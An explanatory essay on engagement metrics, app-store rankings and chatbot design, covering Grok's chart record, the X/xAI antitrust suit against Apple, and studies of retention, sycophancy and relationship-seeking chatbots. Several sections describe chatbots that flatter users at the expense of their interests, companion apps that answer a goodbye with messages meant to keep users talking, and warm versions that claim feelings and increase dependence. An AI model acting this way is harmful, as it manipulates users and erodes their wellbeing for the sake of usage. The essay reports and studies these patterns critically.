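# Engagement metrics, app-store rankings and the design of AI chatbots

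## The numbers chatbot companies compete on

An AI chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a statistical system trained on large amounts of text to produce likely replies. The best known is ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in 2022. Its rivals include Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, xAI's Grok and Meta AI. Other products offer companionship more than help. On Character.AI, Replika, Chai, Talkie or PolyBuzz, a user talks with a character who plays a friend, a lover or someone from a story.

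Investors, journalists and the companies themselves compare AI chatbots by how many people download them, how often those people come back and how long they stay. Critics argue that competing on these numbers leads companies to build chatbots that flatter users, flirt with them and press them to stay, and that this harms some users. Others argue that people return to a product because it does them good. Judging between these views requires understanding what the numbers measure.

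### What the numbers count

Engagement is a general term for how much people use a product, measured in visits, messages or time. It does not measure whether they benefit. It includes several narrower measures, and an invented example shows how they relate. Suppose 1,000 people install a new chatbot app on 1 June and all open it that day.

| Measure | What it counts | The invented group |
|---|---|---|
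| Downloads | Installations of the app | 1,000 on 1 June |
| Daily active users | Different people who use the product on a given day | 1,000 on 1 June, 400 on 2 June, 120 on 1 July |
| Monthly active users | Different people who use it at least once in a month | 1,000 in June, 250 in July |
| Day-30 retention | Share of new users who are still using it 30 days later | 120 of 1,000, or 12% |
| Session length | Time between opening the app and leaving it | 360 sessions on 1 July, averaging 10 minutes |
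| Churn | Share of users who stop using (or paying) in a given period | 750 of June's 1,000 stay away all July, or 75% |

The June figure for monthly active users would be 1,000 even if nobody had opened the app a second time. A company that buys enough advertising can therefore report a growing monthly audience while nearly everyone leaves. Investors ask for retention figures because they are harder to raise by spending money.

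Retention and churn do not add up to 100% here because day-30 retention counts only the people who open the app on 1 July, while churn counts those who stay away for the whole month. The other 130 people open it at some point in the month, but not on 1 July. Companies define both measures themselves, so two published figures may not be comparable. Companies that sell subscriptions also track churn among subscribers. If 40 of the group subscribe in June and 6 of them cancel in July, subscriber churn is 15%.

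Averages hide how time is divided among users, which matters more for the question of harm. The 360 sessions on 1 July come to 60 hours, or an average of half an hour for each of the 120 people. But the same total could come from 12 people who talk for three hours each and 108 who leave after about 13 minutes. Worries about dependence mostly concern people like the 12, and none of the measures in the table would reveal them.

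Retention figures vary widely. In its 2023 article *AI Is Taking Over*, the market-research firm Sensor Tower described a "relationship" chatbot that still had 33% of its users 29 days later, and called that rare for any app. Yousef (2025), in *MMM*, found about 100 apps with churn above 80% in 2024, including six that made or edited pictures with AI.

### Companion apps and general assistants

A companion app is a chatbot built around a lasting relationship with a character. A general assistant is built mainly for questions and tasks, though people may also use it for company. In *Explaining companion chatbot*, Rijo (2026) describes how a companion's maker gives the language model a written persona, a memory of earlier conversations, and cues that make the output seem human. Court papers filed in Texas in December 2024 list such cues at Character.AI, including typing indicators, programmed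 pauses and an occasional "um".

Companies now also train general assistants to have an appealing character, and several of these assistants can remember a user from one conversation to the next. In July 2025 xAI went further and added companion characters to the Grok app (*Mapping the Parasocial AI Market*, 2025).

Users have blurred the line between general-purpose chatbots and companion apps even more than the companies have. JCOTS, the commission that advises Virginia's legislature on technology, collected the evidence in *AI Chatbots* (2026). In a 2025 survey of British teenagers, 79% had used an AI "companion", but 78% preferred ChatGPT. The survey evidently counted any chatbot that a teenager treats as a companion, so we can infer little about companion apps from the 79%. The UK's AI Security Institute found that only 5% of people who used AI for emotional support had used a product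 marketed for companionship.

Lawmakers have responded by defining companion chatbots according to what they do. California's law, signed in October 2025, covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many interactions. New York's covers systems that remember the user, raise emotional questions unprompted and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. Both laws exempt customer-service bots and systems marketed for efficiency or technical help, so it is arguable whether they cover an assistant such as ChatGPT.

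The distinction between general and companion chatbots may be meaningful for policy, although JCOTS concluded that it is not. A study the commission cites found that general chatbots responded appropriately to teenagers in a mental-health emergency more than 80% of the time, compared with 22.2% for companion chatbots. The businesses also differ. Rijo calls the depth and duration of the relationship the commercial metric of a companion app, a description that wouldn't fit a tool for writing code.

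### How many people, and for how long

About half of American adults use chatbots and roughly a quarter use them every day, according to *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults conducted in February 2026. ChatGPT alone reaches 44% of adults. Far more adults use chatbots to look up information (42%) than for emotional support or advice (10%) or companionship (4%), according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). Emotional support is more common among adults under 30, one in five of whom get it from a chatbot, according to a companion chart, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (Pew Research Center, 2026).

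ChatGPT's mobile app passed one billion monthly active users worldwide in May 2026, according to Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026). The report also projected that people would spend 36 billion hours in generative-AI apps in the first half of the year, up from 17.2 billion a year earlier. People spent about 23 billion more hours on generative-AI websites in the first quarter alone. These totals include image and video generators as well as chatbots. They are estimates by an outside firm, and the app figures cover only Apple's and Google's stores, so they miss most Android phones in China.

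People spend a modest amount of time on the assistants. *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026) gives about 215 minutes a month for each ChatGPT user, or about seven minutes a day, compared with 120 minutes a month for Claude and 100 for Gemini. Character.AI has more than 20 million monthly users, who spent over an hour and a half a day on it in 2024, according to Sensor Tower's *State of AI Apps 2024* (2024). The real gap is probably smaller, because the ChatGPT figure includes days when a person never opens the app, while the Character.AI figure may count only days of use.

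Session lengths need the same caution. MENA TECH, a technology news site, reports the firm's 2025 totals for generative-AI apps as 48 billion hours and more than a trillion sessions, an average of less than three minutes per session. The web figures for early 2026 (67 billion visits, 23 billion hours) imply about 20 minutes per visit. People may well do longer work at a computer, but some of the difference must come from the rule each system uses to mark the end of a visit.

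People in the United States spent 705 million hours on companion apps, according to DatingNews, a trade site that attributes the figure to Sensor Tower's 2026 report. They spent 280 million hours on dating and social discovery apps. Both figures are apparently for the first quarter. A year earlier the totals were 580 million and 330 million, so time on companion apps rose about 22%. DatingNews also reports that time on companion apps more than doubled worldwide in the first half of 2026, but Sensor Tower reported that growth for generative-AI apps of every kind, and the writer probably mixed up the two.

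Another figure in circulation, that Americans spent 6.7 billion hours on companion apps in the first quarter of 2026, is much larger and very hard to believe. It would be more than a third of the time the whole world spends in generative-AI apps in a quarter. About 11 million American adults, or 4%, use chatbots for companionship. Divided among them, 6.7 billion hours would be nearly seven hours a day each for the whole quarter, while 705 million hours would be about 43 minutes a day. Including teenagers, whom Pew did not survey here, would lower both averages, but not enough to make the larger figure plausible.

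Even the smaller figure depends on what counts as a companion, and Sensor Tower's public summary of the report doesn't define the term. The firm's *State of AI Apps 2026* (Ma, 2026) treats companions and assistants as separate categories, so the 705 million hours probably exclude time people spend confiding in ChatGPT. The total also includes use by people who want a game or a story. DatingNews reports that 12% of the 18- to 24-year-olds in Sensor Tower's survey had used a companion app in the previous three months, and that only a third of those users were looking for real companionship. The figure therefore measures use of a class of products rather than how much time Americans spend with a chatbot as a friend.

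The class's revenue is small but growing quickly. Ma puts it at $150 million in the first quarter of 2026, more than 12 times the figure three years earlier and about 8% of what all generative-AI mobile apps earned. Another data firm, Appfigures, counted only $82 million for the first half of 2025, according to Rijo. Fast growth could explain part of the difference, and different lists of apps could explain the rest. The public rankings are particularly incomplete for sexual products. The venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz regularly publishes a list of the hundred most-used consumer AI products. In the latest edition, *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps*, Moore (2026) dropped products designed mainly for sexual content, but wrote that this did not signal a fall in demand.

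### The argument in four premises

Critics argue that the way the market rewards chatbot companies affects the wellbeing of the people who use their products. Their argument has four premises, and different evidence is relevant to each.

1. Companies are better off when their products rank higher in the app stores' charts and when people use them more. MiniMax, the Chinese maker of Talkie, gives some direct support. In MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), the company told shareholders that revenue from its consumer products had doubled, and it named "higher user engagement" first among the causes (the total includes a video app, so Talkie's share is unknown). It would count against this premise if companies whose users came less often, or stayed for less time, earned as much and raised money as easily.

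2. Those numbers shape what the chatbot does. Staff might choose between two versions of a model by seeing which one keeps more users, or they might train the model on signals that predict a return visit. Either would be engagement optimisation: choosing or training a product's behaviour because it raises engagement or retention. Internal records would count against the premise if they showed companies settling the chatbot's behaviour without looking at usage, or regularly turning down changes that raised it.

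3. Some of the features that raise the numbers harm users. The suspects include flattery, endless follow-up questions, and messages that make a person feel guilty about leaving. Experiments would tell against this if people randomly given such a feature fared no worse, over months, than people without it.

4. The harm comes from the optimisation and not from something else. Lonely or unwell people may seek out chatbots in the first place, and a language model may flatter because flattery is common in the text it learned from. This premise would be in trouble if chatbots that nobody had tuned for engagement harmed similar users just as often.

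Moore's spending data complicate the first premise. Only 4.5% of American consumers were paying for ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude in August 2026, and the top tenth of spenders on consumer AI accounted for about half of the spending. These top spenders mostly buy tools for coding, office work and creative projects. A general assistant's most valuable customers may therefore be people who want to finish a task, whereas a companion app has little to sell except conversation. The premise could easily hold for Talkie and fail for Claude, though subscriptions and advertising may affect this.

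JCOTS notes that design features can create risks even when developers don't intend them. A team can keep whichever version of a chatbot wins its tests without asking why it won. The commission also found little evidence so far that particular features cause emotional harm across the population, and it cites small, short studies in which users became less lonely or less anxious.

The remedy depends on which premises are true. If a feature harms people but companies added it for reasons unrelated to usage figures, a regulator could still ban it, though changing how the market scores companies would achieve very little. If the fourth premise is also true, banning one feature may only lead companies to look for another with the same effect.

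## What an app-store rank measures and rewards

An app-store rank is an app's position in the charts that Apple and Google publish in their stores. Anyone with a phone can look it up, so it is the most public number people use to compare chatbot companies. If chatbots climb the charts because they flirt or cling, that gives the critics' first premise a good deal of support. Whether they do depends on what the stores count when they rank apps, which neither store has fully explained.

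### Charts, search results and editors' picks

People use the word "ranking" for three things in an app store. The top charts list popular apps in order, with separate lists for each country and category. Search results are the apps a store shows in answer to a query. Editors' picks are apps that the store's staff choose. An app can do well in the charts and never appear among the editors' picks. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, has complained that this happened to the company's chatbot, Grok.

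Apple explains its search rankings more fully than its editors' picks or top charts. Apple's *Learn more about search results and ranking* lists the number and quality of an app's ratings and reviews, its downloads, its launch date, and how well its title, keywords and category match the query. Apple's *App Store search* gives developers much the same list, without weights. There is "no checklist" for editors' picks, according to Apple's *Getting featured on the App Store*, but staff consider factors such as design, originality and accessibility. Apple tells developers very little about the top charts. Its *Discovery on the App Store and Mac App Store* describes where customers can find the charts, but not how Apple calculates them.

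Google discloses slightly more. It tells users that popularity heavily influences its top charts, without defining popularity, and that relevance heavily influences its search results, while a team of editors selects featured apps. It also analyses ratings, reviews and engagement to help rank apps generally. Usage could therefore affect an app's place on Google Play, though outsiders cannot tell by how much. Google says the exact weights it uses for search are proprietary.

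Developers told Pierce (2026), in *The biggest app in the whole wide world*, that Apple's charts seem to refresh a few times a day and to reflect downloads over the previous 24 hours. None of them accused Apple of manipulating the order. Other factors seem to count too. MacRumors' *Apple Implementing Changes to App Store Rankings to Promote Better App Discovery* (2013) reported that apps with four or more stars had risen in the charts that July without a matching rise in downloads, while poorly rated apps fell. Apptopia's *App store rank explained* dates a bigger change to 2014 and calls it a misconception that rank equals downloads. Apptopia sells app data, however, and concedes that nobody outside Apple and Google has the formulas.

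These accounts are compatible if recent downloads mostly determine an app's rank and other signals adjust it. In that case, a company that doubled its users' session length would have little reason to expect a higher place in Apple's chart, unless those users also left good ratings or recommended the app to friends.

### How downloads and rank feed each other

Downloads raise an app's rank, and a higher rank brings more downloads because more people see the app. Apple also uses the top charts to choose which apps to suggest in the store's Search tab, and it considers downloads when it ranks search results. A burst of downloads can therefore make an app more visible in several parts of the store.

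A popular app would attract downloads at any rank, so it is hard to measure how many the rank itself adds. The economist Octavian Carare addressed this in *The Impact of Bestseller Rank on Demand* (2012) by relating an app's place in Apple's chart on one day to demand for it the next day. He estimated that consumers would pay about $4.50 more for a top-ranked app than for the same app unranked. The effect fell steeply over the first few places but was still large enough to matter in the top 50.

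Apple does not publish how many downloads correspond to each chart position, so Rajiv Garg and Rahul Telang estimated this in *Inferring App Demand from Publicly Available Data* (2013). They combined Apple's chart of the most-downloaded paid apps with its chart of the highest-earning ones. An app's sales revenue is its price multiplied by its downloads, so they could use the prices and the two rankings to work out how quickly downloads fall as rank worsens. They estimated that the top paid iPhone app had about 150 times as many downloads as the app in 200th place.

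Their curve is a power law: downloads at rank *r* equal downloads at rank 1 divided by *r* raised to a fixed power. A ratio of 150 at rank 200 makes that power about 0.946. Suppose the top app gets 200,000 downloads a day, which is roughly what the developers who spoke to Pierce thought it takes. (Sensor Tower's estimate for apps other than games peaked at 185,000 in 2020, according to iDrop News' *Here's What It Takes for an App to Beat the Rest*.) The curve then gives these figures:

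| Place in the chart | Downloads a day |
|---|---|
| 1st | 200,000 |
| 2nd | 104,000 |
| 10th | 23,000 |
| 50th | 4,900 |
| 200th | 1,300 |

An app in 50th place needs about 18,000 more downloads a day to reach tenth, and then about 177,000 more to reach first. Small improvements to a product can move it around the lower part of the chart, but reaching the top takes an event that brings a surge of downloads. The numbers are only illustrative, since Garg and Telang studied paid apps more than a decade ago and nearly all chatbots are free to install. The table also doesn't show how many downloads an app would gain if Apple moved it to first place, because most of the leading app's 200,000 downloads caused its rank rather than resulted from it.

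The loop usually weakens with each round. Suppose that every 100 downloads today lead to 20 more tomorrow through greater visibility (an invented figure). A one-day burst of 100,000 would lead to 20,000 the next day, 4,000 the day after, and about 25,000 extra downloads in all, a quarter of the original burst, before the effect died away. For the app to stay near the top, new people would still need some other reason to install it.

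### Grok's chart record

Grok offers a rough test of whether companions and sexual content raise an app's rank, because outside firms were already tracking its chart position and downloads when xAI added them. Its best-documented success in the United States came in February 2025, before the sexual content and five months before the companion characters. According to *Grok Dethroned ChatGPT Last Week* (Ariel, 2025), Grok became the most popular app in the US App Store within 24 hours of the Grok 3 model's release that month and stayed there for several days. xAI was offering the model for free and presented it as better than OpenAI's latest. Downloads passed one million within a week, and on one day they exceeded ChatGPT's by a few thousand.

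Grok's companion characters launched on 14 July 2025, five days after the Grok 4 model. The best known was Ani, a flirtatious anime character. BusinessGhana reported estimates by the data firm Appfigures of how each launch affected Grok on Apple devices. The starting download figure in the table's second row is calculated from the reported 40% rise.

| Launch | Daily downloads | Daily revenue |
|---|---|---|
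| Grok 4 (9 July) | 52,000 to 197,000, up 279% | $99,000 to $419,000, up 325% |
| Companions (14 July) | about 122,000 to 171,000, up 40% | about $310,000 to $337,000, up 9% |

The new model raised both downloads and revenue by far more than the companions did, and the companions raised downloads more than revenue.

The 40% figure may understate the companions' effect, because they launched while excitement over Grok 4 was fading and downloads would probably have fallen further without them. A fairly small number of buyers could account for much of the jump in revenue, since xAI introduced a $300-a-month subscription alongside Grok 4. The companions came with a $30 subscription, so anyone who installed the free app out of curiosity would have added a download but no revenue.

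The companions seem to have done little for Grok's rank on the American chart. Grok was third by 12 July, two days before they launched, and had slipped to 17th about a week later. In Japan, Grok reportedly reached first place after Ani appeared. An anime character may well have had more appeal there, but Grok 4 was also less than a week old. Daily Japanese downloads for 9 to 14 July would help to separate the two effects. Monthly data cannot, because both launches fell in July. In the August 2025 edition of the Andreessen Horowitz rankings, Moore put the growth in Grok's mobile use that month at nearly 40%.

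The next rise came in January 2026, during a scandal over sexualised images of real people made with Grok. Grok entered the top ten of Apple's free chart, and its average daily downloads worldwide from 1 to 19 January were 72% higher than in the same days of December, according to Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin's Washington Post investigation, *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*. They treat the rise as a sign that Musk's push for popularity, which included sexual content, had worked. But they also write that Grok climbed as the controversy drew attention to it, and that Musk was promoting a new model at the time. Some people presumably installed Grok to make such images and others because it was in the news, but the download totals don't distinguish between them.

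Grok's place in the top ten in January 2026 was partly a return to where it had been before. It had ranked first in February 2025 and third in July. According to AppleInsider, a trade site openly hostile to Musk's case, it was sixth when Musk complained about the charts in August and 12th in November. Siddiqui and colleagues describe Grok as having hovered dozens of places below ChatGPT, but that cannot have been true throughout 2025.

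Rival apps reached the top without companions. Google's Gemini displaced ChatGPT thanks to an image model called Nano Banana, according to heise online's *Competition at the top of the charts*. 9to5Mac also linked ChatGPT's "skyrocketing adoption" to the pictures people were making with it. That month ChatGPT narrowly beat Instagram and TikTok to become the most downloaded app, and TikTok had 45 million downloads. DeepSeek, a Chinese assistant, briefly held first place shortly before Grok 3. OpenAI's video app Sora stayed in first place for 20 days after its launch, by Pierce's count.

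Most of these apps offered something new that people could show to others. Pictures and videos suit this especially well because each one a user posts elsewhere advertises the app for free. The January images probably helped Grok spread in the same way. Sexual content can help an app rise in the charts, but in these cases a capable new model or a popular image tool helped at least as much.

### The lawsuit over the rankings

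Musk instead blamed Apple for Grok's place. In August 2025 he accused the company of favouring ChatGPT in the App Store, which he called an "unequivocal antitrust violation" (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk broadens his long-running feud with OpenAI's Sam Altman*). Apple replied that its store was "designed to be fair and free of bias", and that experts chose apps for its curated lists using objective criteria. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accused Musk of manipulating his own social network, X, for his own benefit.

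Musk's complaint mixed the app-store charts with Apple's editorial picks. He claimed that no chatbot except ChatGPT could reach first place in the charts, and asked why Apple's editors had left Grok and X off their "must have" list when both apps ranked highly. The second complaint somewhat weakens the first because it relies on the apps' high positions in the charts that Apple was supposedly rigging against him. Editors have discretion, so leaving the apps out could reflect favouritism, but it would not show that anyone had altered the charts.

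Later that month X and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI in a federal court in Texas. According to JURIST's *X targets Apple and OpenAI in antitrust lawsuit*, the plaintiffs alleged that Apple had pushed Grok down its rankings and delayed approval of the app's updates. They mainly challenged a 2024 agreement under which Apple built ChatGPT, and no other chatbot, into the iPhone's software. They argued that this unlawfully restrained trade and helped two dominant firms keep their markets. They put Apple's share of American smartphones at 65% and OpenAI's share of chatbots at 80%. They asked the court to ban the conduct and award triple damages, which could have run to billions of dollars.

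The allegation about the charts looks weak, because the agreement with OpenAI was already in place when DeepSeek and then Grok itself reached first place, and Gemini did so after Musk complained. The argument about integration deserves more attention, because it doesn't require anyone at Apple to have manipulated the charts. According to the complaint, iPhone owners who can already reach a chatbot through Siri, Apple's voice assistant, have less reason to download another one. That would lower Grok's rank even under a neutral formula. But it could also reduce ChatGPT's downloads, since people can use it through Siri without an OpenAI account and may never install the app.

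Apple asked the court to dismiss the case as "speculation upon speculation", heise online reported, and argued that competition law does not require it to sign up every chatbot company at once. Judge Mark Pittman let the case proceed without giving reasons.

On 14 September 2026 X and SpaceXAI, as xAI is now called, asked to drop their claims against Apple permanently, and Pittman agreed the same day (Katz, 2026, *Elon Musk's X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims*). The companies had settled with Apple, though their request did not mention this or give any reasons (Claims Journal, 2026, *Musk's X Corp and SpaceXAI Resolve Antitrust Lawsuit Against Apple*). OpenAI demanded to see the settlement, arguing that its terms might undermine the remaining allegations. Pittman ordered the companies to give him a copy to read in private (Law360, *SpaceXAI, Apple Must Show Texas Judge Antitrust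 Deal Terms*). The court then refused OpenAI access because the settlement was not relevant to the case against it (Law360, *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*). The claims against OpenAI continue, but those against Apple ended without a finding on whether Apple had held down Grok's ranking or a public account of how it calculates its charts.

### Short stays at the top

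Most apps that reach first place don't stay there long, which suggests that the charts don't mainly reward lasting use. Since 2012, 568 apps have been first in Apple's American chart of free apps, according to Sensor Tower data that Pierce obtained. Of these, 478 (84%) stayed there for ten days or fewer, including 130 that stayed for a single day. Restaurant chains such as Taco Bell have reached first place by giving away food to people who install their apps. The streaming service Peacock has been first eight times, nearly always on days when it was showing a big sports event.

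New users who arrive in such a burst often leave quickly. The managing director of BeReal, a photo-sharing app that spent 67 days in first place, told Pierce that people install the app, play with it for a day or two and then stop using it. Focus Friend, an app for cutting down screen time, displaced ChatGPT for one day in August 2025 after two well-known video creators promoted it. Appfigures' *The App That Dethroned ChatGPT Isn't What You'd Expect* (2025) recorded it at 48th two weeks later and off the chart by early September. But a fall in rank doesn't prove that existing users left, because an app that kept all its users would also drop off the chart once new people stopped installing it.

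DeepSeek's fall in the app-store chart, for example, exaggerated its loss of users. It held first place only briefly, but in August 2025, about seven months later, its mobile use was just 22% below its peak, by Moore's figures. Visits to its website had fallen further, by more than 40%.

ChatGPT is the exception among chatbots, with at least 100 days in first place. It led for 22 days before Focus Friend's one day and for 23 days after it. ContentGrip's *ChatGPT beats Google and TikTok as Apple's top app of 2025* (2025) lists it as the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States in 2025. It was fourth in 2024 and outside the top ten in 2023, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Tops Apple App Store Downloads in 2025* (2025). ChatGPT could stay first only because new people kept installing it. Satisfied users may have helped by recommending it, so lasting use can influence rank indirectly.

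Gemini was tenth in Apple's list for 2025. Neither Grok nor any companion app made the top ten, even though Character.AI users spend far longer with it than most people spend with an assistant. A high annual rank requires a steady stream of new users, which long conversations with existing users evidently do not produce.

A brief stay at the top still helps a company. Several developers told Pierce that reaching first place made it easier to get meetings with potential partners, and investors sometimes send messages the same day. In January 2026 Musk boasted on X that Grok was reaching first place "in one country after another". These rewards depend on bursts of downloads and publicity, and a company can get them even if most of the new users soon leave. Competition for rank therefore gives companies a reason to launch features that attract attention, including sexual ones, but much less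 reason to build a chatbot that people find hard to leave. Any pressure to do that must come mainly from subscriptions, advertising, and investors who ask about retention.

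## Whether coming back shows that users benefit

Companies cite retention both to attract investors and to defend their products. They argue that if people keep coming back to a chatbot, it must be doing them some good. Critics answer that people keep going back to slot machines too. The two sides often misunderstand each other because "engaging", "popular", "what users want" and "helpful" seem similar but mean different things.

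### Four things that can come apart

Engagement measures only how much people use an app. Satisfaction is how much they like a reply when they get it. A reflective preference is what they say they want after thinking it over, such as how many evenings a week they would choose to spend on the app. Benefit is whether using the app makes their lives better.

A company records engagement automatically and can measure satisfaction with a thumbs-up button, but it has to ask people about their reflective preferences. Benefit is the hardest to measure because it depends on how the same people would have fared without the product. The four often rise together, but for any two of them, one can rise without the other, as these invented cases show.

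| Pair | How they come apart |
|---|---|
| Engagement and satisfaction | A user gets a perfect answer in one minute and closes the app. |
| Engagement and reflective preference | A user who meant to stop at midnight is still chatting at two. |
| Engagement and benefit | A user doubles her time with a companion and is as lonely as before. |
| Satisfaction and reflective preference | A writer enjoys praise for a draft, although he had decided he wanted blunt criticism. |
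| Satisfaction and benefit | A user likes hearing that she was right in a quarrel, and loses the friend. |
| Reflective preference and benefit | After careful thought, a user follows a chatbot's diet plan, and it makes him ill. |

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, separated several of these in an experiment. They had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person one of five versions of the same model, ranging from cold and formal to "relationship-seeking", which meant warm, personal and ready to claim feelings. To make the versions, the researchers found a pattern in the model's internal activity that went with relationship-seeking behaviour, then added or subtracted it in measured amounts.

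In the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. These ratings measured how people found the conversation, not how much they used the chatbot. By the twentieth conversation, the lead had shrunk to four points. But people with the warm versions reported about six points more sadness on average when conversations ended, and that gap widened over the month. They also became more inclined to seek AI companionship. Yet their emotional and social health was no better than that of people with the cold versions.

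Psychologists distinguish wanting something from liking it. Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as coming to want the chatbot more while liking it less, and 45% as coming to both want and like it more. For every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, about one extra person fell into the first group. The researchers inferred wanting from sadness at parting and fixed how often people talked to the chatbot, so the experiment does not show whether the 23% would have used it more if free to choose.

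### The argument from return

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), a clear statement of the companies' case, OpenAI wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It also tracks how often they return, because it regards repeat visits as a sign that people find ChatGPT useful. In a passage on "healthy use", it announced that ChatGPT would suggest a break during long sessions.

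Inferring that a chatbot is useful because people return to it assumes that they return to what they value, can judge its value, and can easily leave. Economists often reason this way, and call the idea that people's choices show what they want "revealed preference". It is a sensible starting point, since users know far more about their own lives than a company or a regulator does. It is also convincing for much of what people do with ChatGPT. A programmer, for example, finds out within minutes whether the code runs, and can try a rival assistant the same afternoon.

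People return to what they value, but they also return out of habit or loneliness, or because a notification appeared. Some companion apps answer a goodbye with messages that keep people in the conversation without giving them any enjoyment. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, participants grew sadder at parting while they enjoyed the warm versions less, so wanting another conversation is weak evidence that the last one was good.

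How well people can judge a chatbot's value depends on what they use it for. Someone who asks for advice about a quarrel never finds out how different advice would have turned out. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), some participants discussed personal conflicts with a sycophantic chatbot, one that flatters or agrees with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests, while others used a non-sycophantic version. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot rated its replies more highly, trusted it more and said they were more likely to return, but they were less willing to repair the conflict. Its replies mentioned the other person less often, which made it harder to notice what the advice had left out. The result shows that people can plan to return to a chatbot because it took their side. It doesn't prove that the advice harmed them, since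 some may have been right not to make peace.

However, people don't always misjudge whether a chatbot helps them. Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned participants to discuss either personal matters or British politics. Those who discussed personal matters rated the chatbot about four points less helpful but relied on it more, in that they were more likely to want to take problems to it between sessions or to act on what it told them. After a month, their emotional health was very slightly worse than that of the politics group. They apparently noticed that the conversations weren't helping much, but their reliance grew anyway. This is stronger evidence against the claim that people return to what they value than against the claim that they can judge its value.

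Anyone can delete a companion app, but they usually lose a character that no other company offers. At the end of the experiment, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. Some were surely just being polite, but those who said goodbye had also reported far more sadness at parting. The chatbot's memory of past conversations mostly made no difference in this experiment, at least over four weeks, although critics often suspect that such memory keeps people attached.

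### A user with two minds

Even someone who judges a product correctly and can leave at any time may stay longer than she wants. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) explains this with a bowl of crisps at a party. A guest eats nearly all the crisps, so the host concludes that the guest loves them and refills the bowl. But the guest may have been hoping that the host would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

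Their mathematical model divides the user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. They designed it for feeds of posts and videos, but each item can just as well be a chatbot's reply. The reflective self gets a value *v* from each reply for as long as it remains interested, and after each reply there is a probability *q* that its interest continues. Reading a reply also costs *W*, the value of whatever else the person could have done with the time. The impulsive self considers only the reply in front of it. With probability *p*, that reply tempts it to carry on, and the reflective self gets no say. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the content's "moreishness". On average:

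Replies read = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

Net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The first term in each line covers the time when the reflective self is still interested, and the second covers the time after it has had enough but the impulsive self keeps reading. If *v* is 2, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.8, the reflective self wants five replies on average and gains 1 from each, for a benefit of 5. Each further reply gives the user nothing and reduces the benefit by 1. If the company changes only moreishness, the results are as follows.

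| Moreishness (*p*) | Replies read | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 (five-sixths) | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

Engagement doubles as the user's benefit falls to zero. In the last row, a visit would run to 14 replies and leave the user 4 worse off, so the reflective self stays away. The company would see sessions lengthen until the user suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to going "cold turkey" and prove that when a company can change only moreishness, the setting that maximises engagement always leaves the user with no benefit.

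A company could also have reached eight replies by making them better. If *p* stays at 0 and *q* rises to 0.875, the user reads eight replies and gains 8 instead of 2. Session length is the same in both cases, so an A/B test (an experiment that compares two versions of a product on randomly chosen users) could not distinguish them by session length alone. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the company wants only to make its users happy, but it still goes wrong because it treats use as a sign of happiness.

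The model makes an assumption that favors companies. The reflective self decides whether to visit and correctly predicts how much it will gain on average, so nobody keeps returning to a product that leaves them worse off. OpenAI therefore has a good reason to pay more attention to return visits than to time spent. But return visits don't show how large the benefit is. A user at 0.75 comes back just as readily as a user at 0 but gets less than half the benefit. And if the impulsive self opens the app, perhaps by tapping a notification at work, even daily visits may leave the user worse off.

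The model fits chatbots imperfectly because it treats each item as independent of the one before, whereas each message in a conversation builds on earlier ones. It also equates what people want on reflection with what they really want. But people sometimes feel guilty about harmless pleasures, and someone who says she should chat less may simply have absorbed other people's disapproval.

Defenders of the companies can add that most things people value are habit-forming. A good novel keeps its readers up too late, and people who enjoy running often feel restless when they miss a day. To represent this in the model, suppose that making replies more moreish also makes them more valuable, so that *v* rises by 0.08 each time *p* rises by 0.1. The benefit then climbs from 5 to 6 as *p* goes from 0 to 0.5, and falls to zero when *p* is just below 0.9. In this case, a regulator who banned all moreishness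 would make the user worse off.

If good and bad products both form habits, a habit doesn't prove harm, but users coming back is also weak evidence that they benefit. We could learn more by asking people to stop using a product for a while. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people gave up social media and were no less happy, and in some cases happier. A chatbot company could run the same test to learn whether its product is good for users.

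### What each way of making money rewards

How much a company loses by confusing use with benefit depends on what its customers pay for. With a flat subscription, the company collects the same fee however much a person uses the product, but it pays for the computing behind every reply. Suppose two people each pay $20 a month. One asks a few questions a week and costs $2 to serve, while the other talks for hours every day and costs $30. The company makes $18 on the first and loses $10 on the second. It wants people to use the product enough to renew and not much more, unless it can sell heavy users a more expensive plan.

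OpenAI says that its goals match its users' because people whom ChatGPT really helps will subscribe "for the long haul". The claim is most plausible for subscriptions like ChatGPT's, which give a company no reason to prolong a conversation. But the company also gains from anything that stops people from cancelling. Someone who keeps subscribing because he can't bear to lose a chatbot companion brings in as much revenue as someone it helps.

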